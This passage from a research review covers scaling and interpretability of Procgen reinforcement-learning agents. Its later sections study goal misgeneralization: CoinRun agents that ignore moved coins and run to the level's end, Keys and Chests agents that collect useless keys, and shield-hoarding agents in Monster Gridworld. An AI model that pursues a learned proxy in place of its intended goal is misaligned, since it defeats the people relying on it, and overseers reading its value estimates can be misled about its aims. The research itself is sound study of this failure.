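For the Procgen games, the best network size grew as computation raised to an exponent between about 0.40 and 0.65. With 100 times the computation, the best network would be 6 to 20 times larger, and the rest of the increase would go into playing more. Hilton and colleagues caution against relying on the exact exponents, because the learning curves are noisy and the results for different computation budgets come from the same training runs.

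In CoinRun, the ratio of failed to successful episodes is a simpler measure that also varies smoothly. Along the most compute-efficient path, this ratio falls as $I^{-0.40}$ in the easy setting and $I^{-0.48}$ in the hard one. Ten times the computation therefore cuts it by a factor of about 2.5 in the easy setting and 3 in the hard one. An agent that misses the coin in 10% of easy levels would then miss it in about 4%.

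The fitted curves also suggest a limit on how much width can speed up learning. In the hard setting of StarPilot, an infinitely wide network would still need about half as many steps as the largest trained network to reach the same final score.

Hilton and colleagues also varied the depth of narrow networks, from 1 to 64 residual blocks per stage. When they measured size by parameter count, the best size for a given budget was quite different from the width results. The results were much more similar when they measured size by the arithmetic needed to process one image. Their parameter counts for the depth experiments left out the condensing layer, which would have added between 16% and 90% of the parameters but at most 2% of the arithmetic. A parameter count can therefore be a misleading measure of an IMPALA network's size.

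### Why a wider network might score higher

Wider networks may generalize better for several plausible reasons, which don't exclude each other. The simplest is that they are easier to train. This fits the finding that they improve faster even on unlimited levels, where memorization can't affect the score. But easier training can't explain every difference in generalization between networks. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, Nature-CNN scores only 1.3 points below IMPALA on those levels but almost 10 points below it on new ones.

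A second explanation is that wider networks learn better features. Each extra channel adds a filter that can detect another pattern. Filters start out random, so a layer with more of them is more likely to contain some that already respond to something useful, such as the edge of a saw. The Procgen width experiment compared scores but didn't examine features, so it neither supports nor rules out this explanation.

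Song and colleagues tested a third explanation, implicit regularization. Many settings of the weights can fit the training levels. According to this explanation, training steers larger networks toward simpler solutions, which tend to generalize better, even though the training objective doesn't reward simplicity.

The cleanest test in "Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" used a control problem in which the best action is a fixed matrix multiplied by the state of the system. Each observation combined 100 numbers that meant the same thing in every level with 1,000 that depended on the level. A policy could overfit by relying on the second group. The policy was a product of matrices, which is itself a matrix, so widening the inner layers didn't let it represent anything new. Extra width still reduced the generalization gap and the norm of the final matrix, which must have been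 an effect of how training proceeds.

They also found that width helped in some simulated control tasks, depending on the type of neuron. In CoinRun, larger networks without convolutions also scored higher when trained on unlimited levels. But they cite earlier gridworld experiments that found no such pattern, and suggest that the effect may occur only when the agent can rely on irrelevant parts of the image.

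In another test, the agent saw only the part of the observation that depended on the level, so it could succeed only by memorizing. On a version of the control problem with image inputs, Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorize 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-Large couldn't memorize even 2. A network with more parameters therefore doesn't necessarily memorize more levels, but these networks also differ in depth, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width.

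A fourth possible explanation is interference between situations, where an update that helps the agent on one screen also changes what it does on others. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure this by computing the gradient for each of two situations (the change in the weights that would most improve the agent there) and taking the inner product of the two. A positive result means that learning about one situation helps in the other, and a negative result means that it undoes progress there. A wider network might have more room to keep conflicting updates apart.

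Less interference isn't always better, however. In temporal-difference learning, where an agent trains its predictions partly on its own later predictions, Bengio and colleagues found that low interference went with a larger generalization gap. An agent whose updates never affect other situations has to learn each situation separately. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that agents that learn only values tend to learn this way, while in agents that learn a policy directly, an update on one screen has more effect on the others. A useful account of width would have to show that it reduces harmful interference and keeps the helpful kind, but the Procgen width experiment didn't measure either.

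### Where the parameters sit

Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found in *Impoola* that much of the IMPALA network's size is in its condensing layer, where it isn't needed. They report discovering this by accident while trying to remove unneeded weights from across the network. A programming mistake removed nearly all of the condensing layer's weights and no others, and the agent still played well.

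A 3×3 convolution uses the same nine weights for each pair of input and output channels everywhere in the image, whereas the condensing layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position. In the standard network, the condensing layer has 524,544 parameters, or 83.8% of the total, and the 15 convolutional layers together have 97,600.

Impoola averages each channel over the grid before this layer, an operation called global average pooling. At a width multiplier of 2, the layer receives 64 inputs instead of 4,096. The table gives parameter counts for 64×64 images, including the final layers of the actor and the critic. The figures for widths 3 and 4 come from the same calculation.

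| Network | Width | Convolutional layers | Condensing layer | Total | Share in condensing layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMPALA | 1 | 97,600 | 524,544 | 626,256 | 83.8% |
| IMPALA | 2 | 388,736 | 1,048,832 | 1,441,680 | 72.8% |
| IMPALA | 3 | 873,408 | 1,573,120 | 2,450,640 | 64.2% |
| IMPALA | 4 | 1,551,616 | 2,097,408 | 3,653,136 | 57.4% |
| Impoola | 2 | 388,736 | 16,640 | 409,488 | 4.1% |
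| Impoola | 4 | 1,551,616 | 33,024 | 1,588,752 | 2.1% |

On unseen levels in the easy setting, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. The Impoola network was also wider, because Trumpp and colleagues tested Impoola up to a width of 4 and IMPALA up to a width of 3. When both had a width of 2, Impoola still did better with 72% fewer parameters, but it needed almost as much computation, at about 117 million multiplications per image compared with 118 million for IMPALA.

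The improvement in the easy setting was mostly in generalization. IMPALA was only slightly behind on the 200 training levels but further behind on new levels. In the hard setting, it was behind on both.

Averaging shrinks the condensing layer and also discards information about where in the image each pattern appeared. To examine the second effect, Trumpp and colleagues shifted all the fish in scenes from BigFish together by up to eight pixels. The fish kept their relative positions, so the best action should have stayed about the same. IMPALA's action probabilities changed substantially, while Impoola's changed much less.

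This would explain why Impoola helps most in games where the player moves around a fixed screen. In CoinRun, the camera keeps the player at the center, so a saw at a given spot in the image is always the same distance from the player, which makes absolute position useful. In the easy setting, CoinRun and Ninja were the only games in the detailed comparison where IMPALA had an advantage, especially early in training, and IMPALA's CoinRun curve later showed signs of overfitting. In the hard setting, Impoola finished ahead in the games with a centered camera. You therefore can't infer how much pooling helps in CoinRun from the average gain across Procgen.

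Trumpp and colleagues came closer to isolating the first effect in their 2026 study of image resolution. They cut the output of the condensing layer in a width-3 IMPALA network from 256 numbers to 50, without any pooling. This removes about four fifths of the layer's weights but keeps the position information. Scores fell on training levels and rose on new ones, so an oversized condensing layer seems to encourage overfitting even apart from any effect of position information.

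### When widening makes agents worse

Larger networks have been a problem for many agents that learn the value of each action instead of a policy. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls adding parameters without losing performance a continuing challenge, and lists several special designs that make it possible. For *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024), Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro widened the IMPALA networks of two such agents, DQN and Rainbow, and gradually removed most of the weights during training. Removing weights helped more when the original network was larger.

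Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to the same layer as the Impoola paper did. They trained Rainbow with an IMPALA network on 20 Atari games, for 200 million steps with five repeats. Scores fell when they made every layer four times as wide. Scores fell by almost as much when they widened only the first layer after the convolutions, until the network had as many parameters as the fully widened one. The loss therefore came mainly from the connection between the convolutions and that layer.

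In their main experiments, Sokar and Castro widened that layer by factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8. With global average pooling before the layer, larger networks scored higher instead of lower. Pooling also beat more complicated remedies, including removing 90% of the weights. Those remedies worked better on this one connection than on the whole network, which supports the diagnosis. Taking the largest value on each grid instead of the average worked less well, so a small connection isn't the only thing that matters.

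Most of this evidence comes from Atari, where agents train and test on the same games, so it concerns learning more than generalization. Pooling also improved the scores of enlarged Rainbow networks on Procgen. Widening hurt in Sokar and Castro's experiments but helped in the Procgen width experiment. These results don't contradict each other, because Sokar and Castro mostly enlarged the layer after the convolutions, while the Procgen experiment added convolutional channels.

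The algorithm matters too. Trumpp and colleagues tried gradual weight removal with PPO on Procgen for the Impoola paper and saw no improvement, perhaps because the method was developed for value-learning agents or because training was short. The two papers also report different problems inside the network. Both measured dormant neurons, whose output stays close to zero. Sokar and Castro found them mainly in the layer after the convolutions in Rainbow. Trumpp and colleagues found that in PPO, the share in that layer started high but fell during training, while dormant neurons accumulated in the second convolutional layer.

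Widening the networks of value-learning agents can work well when the architecture is suited to it. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) tested networks designed for scaling on simulated control tasks. It varied width from 256 to 4,096 units and kept depth fixed, because earlier work had found larger gains from increasing width than from increasing depth.

### Sharper images

A wider network can't use detail that is missing from the image. At Procgen's resolution of 64×64 pixels, some details are hard to make out, such as which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. In a 2026 study, Trumpp and colleagues built a version of Procgen that draws the same scenes at 48×48 to 112×112 pixels, and trained IMPALA and Impoola networks with widths of 2, 3 and 4.

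IMPALA's condensing layer grows with resolution because the final grid has more positions. At 112 pixels the grid is 14×14, and a network of width 4 has about 6.4 million weights in this layer, three times as many as at 64 pixels. In Impoola the layer stays the same size because averaging reduces any grid to one number per channel.

On unseen levels in the easy setting, Impoola's best normalized score was 0.674, with a width of 4 and 112-pixel images. This was 28% higher than IMPALA's best score of 0.527, with a width of 4 and 80-pixel images. IMPALA got worse at higher resolutions, and its best result came more from its width than from its sharper images. Impoola's best score was about 18% higher than its score at width 2 and 64 pixels, which implies that the lower score was about 0.57, still above IMPALA's best.

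Most of the networks scored about 0.9 on their 200 training levels, so they differed mainly in how well they generalized. For Impoola at width 4, the gap between scores on training and unseen levels shrank from about 0.3 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112. The remaining gap is still large, and adding training levels would be expected to close more of it than changing the network did.

Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot. It helped little in CoinRun, because 64 pixels are already enough to show the obstacles. In the hard setting, both networks benefited from higher resolution, and the wider one gained more. Training at 112 pixels takes about 2.7 times as long as at 64.

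### Differences between the protocols

The table lists the main width experiments, but scores from different papers are hard to compare because the training settings differ. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad runs.

| | Cobbe and colleagues, Procgen | Trumpp and colleagues, 2025 | Trumpp and colleagues, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
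| Setting | Hard, 200 million steps | Easy, 25 million steps | Easy, 25 million steps |
| Learning rate at width 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Learning rate at width 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Discount factor | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average across games | Mean | Interquartile mean | Interquartile mean |
| Repeats | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The lower discount factor makes distant rewards count for much less. A CoinRun coin worth 10 points counts as 6.1 instead of 9.5 when it is 50 steps away, and as less than 0.1 at 500 steps. The papers also differ on the number of training levels in the hard setting. The Procgen paper recommends 500, the Impoola paper uses 1,000, and the resolution study gives 500 in its setup description and 1,000 in its results.

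Cobbe and colleagues lowered the learning rate as networks got wider, and Hilton and colleagues also found that making it proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ worked well. The two newer papers instead give a rule that multiplies the rate by half the width, so wider networks get a higher rate. If the researchers used this rule as printed, their width-4 networks trained with a rate almost three times as high as the older rule would give, and part of any difference between widths could come from the learning rate. This applies to the 17% result, which compares a width of 4 with a width of 3, but not to the 28% result, which compares two width-4 networks trained with the same rate.

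## What the network comes to represent as levels are added

Agents trained on more levels play new ones better, but test scores don't show what their networks have learned to detect in the image. For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined networks trained on the original version of CoinRun and checked whether their findings depended on the number of training levels.

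### Tracing a value estimate back to the image

The main network was a simplified IMPALA network with five convolutional layers and no residual connections, and it was trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on freshly generated levels. The researchers simplified it to make it easier to study. Cutting the number of convolutional layers helped most, because the network then detected objects mainly in the third layer instead of across several.

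Because CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, the critic's value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for time. Attribution divides this estimate among the parts of the image that raised or lowered it.

Let $A$ be the activations of the third layer and $F$ the rest of the network, which turns them into a value estimate. The obvious method is to multiply each activation by how sensitive the estimate currently is to it. This can go wrong when the sensitivity changes along the way. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a saw detector has an activation of 2, and that the estimate falls by 0.1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 but no further after that. At 2 the sensitivity is zero, so the obvious method assigns the saw no effect. The researchers instead used integrated gradients, which averages the sensitivity while all the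 activations grow together from zero to their actual values:

$$A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, the average sensitivity is −0.05, and multiplying it by 2 gives the full drop of 0.1. The attributions across the layer add up to the value estimate minus what the network would output if every activation were zero.

Each attribution belongs to one position in the image and one of the layer's 32 channels, which is too much detail to read. The researchers therefore used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern, or feature, was close to a single channel. The researchers labeled each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most strongly. They found features for coins, saws, left-moving enemies, long and short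 left-facing walls, and the ends of platforms. Some features were mixed, such as one that responded both to enemies moving right and to the agent.

The labels also helped explain some of the network's mistakes. In one frame, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall had activated the coin feature. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent, gray-blue against a mottled background, activated the saw feature.

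### Blinding the agent to saws

A feature that responds to saws might still have no influence on play. To test this, the researchers edited the network's weights so that the next layer no longer received the saw feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction among the channels, the edit multiplies the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the signal that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They made a second network blind to left-moving enemies in the same way, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by the object that killed it.

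| | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deaths from saws rose about 34-fold and other deaths hardly changed, so the agent uses this feature to avoid saws. The edit had only about 40% of the effect of making the saws invisible. Repeating it raised this to about 50% before other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. The second edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around.

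### From 100 levels to 100,000

The researchers then trained two networks at each of seven level counts, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers independently scored eight features from each network, judging whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. A background object, for example, should have no effect. The table gives averages over the two networks and, for the feature scores, over both scorers.

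| Training levels | Solved, training (%) | Solved, unseen (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Range of the four scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

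The share of interpretable features rises from about a fifth to more than four fifths as levels are added. The dip between 300 and 1,000 levels is probably noise. One researcher scored one 100-level network at 53%, while the other three scores at 100 levels average 9%. Without that outlier, the share is flat up to 1,000 levels and then climbs steeply.

Interpretability doesn't rise in proportion to test scores. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the success rate on new levels improved by 11 points with no clear change in the features. Between 3,000 and 30,000 training levels, it improved by 9 points, but the share of interpretable features more than doubled.

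Hilton and colleagues call these results primarily illustrative. The scoring was subjective, and the scorers could partly guess the level count from how smoothly the value estimate rose during an episode. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which made finding a trend more likely. With only two networks per level count, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the difference between the two ends of the table is much larger than the disagreement between scorers.

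### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain the trend: interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data is diverse enough at that level. The rationale for "only if" is that a feature people can recognize, such as "saw", has to work across many situations, while a network trained on few situations can do just as well with features that fit only those. The "if" part is less strict, because a network need not learn about something that varies but doesn't matter for the task.

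The hypothesis would explain why the clear features were all objects, since CoinRun's generator randomizes little besides which objects appear and where. At a lower level of abstraction, the game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the network's early layers seemed mostly to have memorized particular arrangements of colored pixels. More abstractly, the game always follows the same few rules, and the researchers couldn't decipher the features in later layers, which mixed several objects together.

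One of the researchers' own experiments fits the diversity hypothesis less well. A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to start from random noise and adjust the image until the neuron responds strongly. With the CoinRun network, this produced only clouds of color. To test whether a lack of visual variety was the cause, the researchers retrained the network with randomly generated artwork and with noise in the images. Neither made a noticeable difference. They suggest that diversity may need to be judged relative to what the task requires, since an agent can still play CoinRun using simple visual shortcuts. They describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

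### Features that identify the level

In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each episode, and the features behind it focused on irrelevant background objects. The network appeared to have memorized how much time was left in each level.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) uses two levels of Ninja to illustrate why a critic would learn to recognize individual levels. Both levels begin with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, but their backgrounds differ. The correct action in both is to move right, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. At a discount factor of 0.999, the 10-point reward is therefore worth 9.76 at the start of the first level and 9.51 at the start of the second. The end of the level is off the screen, so the critic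 can predict both values correctly only by recognizing the level, for instance by its black or blue background.

Agents trained on other Procgen games show the same pattern as the CoinRun networks. In one Ninja level, the value estimate rose almost linearly over the episode for an agent trained on 200 levels, but not for an agent trained on 10,000. In Plunder and Maze, agents trained on more levels had a larger critic error and a higher test score. With more levels, the network apparently no longer predicts the time left accurately and relies instead on features that work in any level.

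Raileanu and Fergus gave the actor and critic separate networks to keep this information from the actor, which normally shares the critic's features. Earlier attempts to separate them had failed because the actor learns little without the richer training signal from predicting rewards. They therefore had the actor's network also predict the advantage of each action, which depends less on how much of the level remains. Across Procgen, test scores were 62% higher than PPO's and training scores were 31% higher. When the actor's network predicted value instead, the agent did worse on new levels in the four games they tried.

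A further change was meant to remove information about elapsed time from the actor's features. Another network was trained to predict which of two screens came first in an episode, and the actor's network was trained to make this impossible. This raised the advantage over PPO only from 62% to 64%, well within the variation between runs, so nearly all of the benefit came from the separate networks and the change in what the actor's network predicts.

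In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garcin, McInroe and colleagues measured how much the actor and the critic each encode about which level is being played. They trained PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games in the standard easy setting and sampled 4,096 moments of play from the training levels. They then estimated the mutual information between the network's features and the level, as a fraction of the information about the level available in the images. A shared network kept 65% of that information. With separate networks, the actor kept 52%, about a fifth less than the shared network, and the critic kept 88%, about a third more.

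Separate actor and critic networks outscored a shared network with four times as many parameters as the pair, so their doubled total parameter count doesn't explain why they do better. At these sizes, removing the conflict between actor and critic helped more than enlarging a shared network.

Garcin and colleagues adapt the bound from Bertran and colleagues to use the information in the actor's features. Because the bound depends on a square root, a fifth less information lowers the bound by only about a tenth. In practice, the amount of level information is an imperfect guide to test scores. Phasic policy gradient is a variant of PPO that periodically trains the actor's features to predict value. Its actors keep 75% of the level information, yet its agents do better on new levels than standard PPO agents. This is probably because the extra training uses much larger and more varied batches,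 so much of what the actor learns about value holds in every level. The experiments all used 200 training levels, so they don't show how these percentages change with the level count.

The critic's need to know the level is a source of overfitting, but a critic that can't tell levels apart also disrupts the actor's training. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how. Suppose three possible actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy level, and the same actions earn 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. If the agent picks among them at random, the average reward is 0.8 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one, and a critic that can't distinguish the levels predicts 0.5 for both. Training then makes even the worst action in the easy level more likely, because it earns more than 0.5, and even the best action in the hard level less likely, because it earns less. These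 errors cancel out on average, but individual updates can still push the agent the wrong way.

Their remedy is to give the critic, but not the actor, a label identifying the current training level. Across the 16 Procgen games, this raised the normalized return on unseen levels by 21% or 41%, depending on the critic's design. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so it can play new levels that have no label.

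### Detecting the coin and aiming for it

The coin feature shows that the network can represent coins, and attribution shows that the critic's value estimate responds to them. Neither result establishes that the well-trained CoinRun agent pursues the coin, because the actor chooses the actions, and Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic can learn different proxies in CoinRun.

Even the critic's response is hard to interpret, because coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues describe a value estimate that should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The estimates would be much the same in ordinary levels, but the coin's attribution would be three times as large in the second case.

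*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that reading a property off a network's activations establishes that the property is present, but a causal claim requires evidence that the network uses it. The edits supplied that evidence for saws and left-moving enemies, but the researchers didn't report a similar edit for coins. Such an edit might not have changed the agent's success rate in standard levels, because an agent that runs to the right-hand end would collect the coin whether or not it could detect it. A useful test needs levels where the coin is somewhere else, or edits that change where the agent goes, like those later researchers made to a maze network.

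jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, ran the published network from the 2020 study on levels with the coin moved. Unless it happened to run into the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The same network thus had a clear coin feature and a policy that didn't aim for coins.

jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer raised the value estimate, and no single feature represented coins. Several features included coins along with saws or colored ground. How the network detects coins therefore seems to depend partly on where they appear, though jbkjr and Langosco call these results somewhat inconclusive.

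In a comment on their post, Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but was more cautious about the features. The modified levels came from the Procgen version of CoinRun, which lacks the speed squares this network had trained with, so more than the coin's position had changed. The analysis had also picked out a new set of features from the modified levels. The original coin feature might still have been there but affected the value estimate too weakly to be selected. If its effect was weaker, either the early layers were responding less to coins or the later layers were using that response less.

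## What agents pursue when the coin moves or keys are plentiful

### Moving the coin

The network from the 2020 study had trained on one version of CoinRun and met the moved coins in another. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this complication by training and testing new agents on the Procgen version. (The group later expanded the paper and renamed it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.)

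The agent, an IMPALA network, trained with PPO in the hard setting for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. The test levels had new layouts, and the coin was at a random spot that the agent could reach.

Like the 2020 network, the agent avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end of the level, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

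The new layouts are an unlikely cause. An agent trained on 100,000 levels, about ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the generalization gap in Procgen games, should do about as well on new levels as on old ones if the coin stays in its usual place. The standard test alone would have shown almost perfect generalization.

The large training set also makes the failure easier to interpret. An agent trained on only 100 levels often fails new ones even with the coin in its usual place, which would obscure what it was heading for. Koch and colleagues list a varied training set as a precondition for this kind of failure, and they counted two outcomes separately. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. In a goal failure, it misses the coin and reaches the end. (Goal failures became rarer when they moved a small share of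 the coins during training.)

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins will still collect many of them, because CoinRun levels are narrow and the coin often lies in its path. The score on moved-coin levels therefore needs a baseline. One option is to make the coin invisible but still reward the agent for touching it, so that the agent collects coins only by accident. The network is the same in both conditions, so any difference in score comes from seeing the coin.

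*Goal Misgeneralization* reports this comparison for a much larger setup. Its agents trained on almost 100 million levels with an algorithm other than PPO, and their network had a memory and four times the usual number of channels. Over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes, agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not they could see the coin.

In a later replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected 59.13% of the coins. They used a different baseline, a simple program that randomly switched between moving right, jumping right and pressing right and down together. This program collected 55.50%.

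With so many test levels, a difference of 3.63 points is probably not due to chance, but it isn't evidence that the agent aims for coins. The baseline program doesn't use the screen, so it dies or gets stuck more often than a trained agent and therefore runs into fewer coins. Armstrong and colleagues give the same explanation. The invisible-coin baseline is the better control because it keeps the agent's skill the same. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores look quite different from those in the original paper because the two baselines aren't interchangeable.

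In one level, the standard agent reached the right-hand wall and jumped up and down there indefinitely, with the coin visible on the screen behind it. A successful episode normally ends when the agent reaches the coin, so with the coin moved, nothing ended the episode at the wall, and the agent had never had to do anything after getting there.

The same paper shows that an agent can collect more of these coins. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, used its proprietary method, ACE, to train an agent further on levels with moved coins. The agent first recorded images from 50 such levels without receiving any reward. ACE then produced two possible goals for the original reward: reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. After a person picked the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps with ACE's estimate of that reward.

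| | Coins collected (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Program that moves right and jumps at random | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| ACE, pursuing both guesses equally | 65.42 |
| ACE, after a person picked the coin | 71.70 |

The extra training was 0.05% as long as the standard agent's 200 million steps. That is very little time to learn a platform game, so the agent probably already had most of the skills it needed to reach the extra coins. This affects whether the standard agent's failure counts as goal misgeneralization, because *Goal Misgeneralization* applies the term only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The paper provisionally treats an agent as capable of a task if a little extra training lets it do the task well.

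### What the critic values

The actor ignores moved coins, but the critic might still respond to them. Koch and colleagues first examined this with pixel-by-pixel attribution maps of the critic's value estimate. The wall at the end of the level had a large effect on the estimate, and the coin, enemies and saws sometimes did too. The direction of the effects was hard to interpret, since a saw sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so the researchers concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin. In one test episode they followed in full, the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall than in response to the coin.

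The expanded version of the paper adds two more direct tests. In one, the researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The critic valued the end wall most, not the coin. In the other, they changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases, although you might expect it to stop at the wall if the actor had also been aiming for it.

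The actor and critic had thus learned different proxies. The critic's proxy was the wall, while the actor's was closer to "keep going right". Both work in standard levels, where going right leads to the wall and the coin beside it.

The critic and the actor can respond to different things because the critic predicts reward and the actor chooses actions. A wall that appears only at the end of the level is an excellent clue for predicting reward, while moving right is a good action on almost every screen. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the critic predicts 9.0 before the wall comes into view and 9.5 afterward. A step to the right that brings the wall into view then has an advantage of about 0.5, so training makes that step more likely. The critic's response to the wall has helped train the actor, but the actor has learned only to move right on that kind of screen.

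The actor and critic share everything but their final layers, so the difference must come from how those layers use the same visual features. Other evidence suggests that the actor's and critic's tasks favor different information. Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate networks and examined their features on consecutive screens. Compared with a shared network's features, the actor's contained more information about which action the agent had taken between the screens and less about how one screen followed from the other. The critic's features showed the opposite change.

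The passable wall is a limited test because training episodes ended when the agent took the coin beside the wall, so the actor never got feedback about what to do beyond that point. An actor that had learned to head for the wall might also keep running after passing through it, because it had never learned to stop. The result does show that the critic is a poor guide to the agent's behavior, since anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected the agent to stay near the wall.

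### Keys without chests

The proxy in CoinRun is a place that happens to coincide with the reward, but Koch and colleagues also tested a proxy that the agent needs to earn the reward. Following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett, they adapted Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches, and it opens a chest by touching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

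The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The top right corner of the screen also shows pictures of the keys the agent is holding. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened.

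A key is valuable only for opening a chest, so another key is useful only while the agent has picked up fewer keys than there are chests in the maze. Every key is useful in a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, but only the first five are useful in a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests. An agent that collects only useful keys and one that collects every key it can find would behave identically in the training mazes. Training therefore never penalized the agent for ignoring whether a key was useful, and the agent kept collecting keys when they had no further use.

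Collecting extra keys delays opening the last chest. At the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of that chest by about 10%. If the episode ends before the agent opens the chest, the agent gets no reward for it.

Koch and colleagues found that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. That comparison may exaggerate the problem, since even a perfect player would earn less in a maze with fewer chests. The agent's detours are better evidence, because a perfect player wouldn't make them.

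The proxy goal is also less clear than in CoinRun. Koch and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but a rule such as "get all the keys, then finish the chests" would also fit much of the behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later studied a version of the game. They also found the proxy goal hard to define, and instead measured how many keys the agent held.

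*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses Keys and Chests to illustrate why it matters whether an agent fails through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong goal. An agent might plan ahead using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Better predictions would normally help the agent in new situations, but if the second model overvalues keys, they would make the agent better at collecting keys it doesn't need.

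*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a second example, Monster Gridworld, in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points. When a monster attacks a shielded agent, the monster and one shield disappear. Shields are therefore useless once all the monsters have gone.

One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. They were then tested on 200-step episodes, in which trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on. The group kept collecting shields, and picked up more shields and fewer apples than agents that had trained on 200-step episodes.

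However, the agents overvalued shields only partly. Their behavior fell between always preferring shields to apples and preferring them only when there were monsters. An agent can thus learn some of the conditions under which a means is useful without learning all of them. Training also gave the agents some evidence of the difference between shields and apples, since apples earned points and shields never did.

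### Habit or goal

Even if all of these results are correct, "goal" may be the wrong word for what the CoinRun agent learned. It may just have a habit of moving right and jumping when something is in the way. If so, its skill generalized to the new levels, but it had no goal that could have generalized or failed to.

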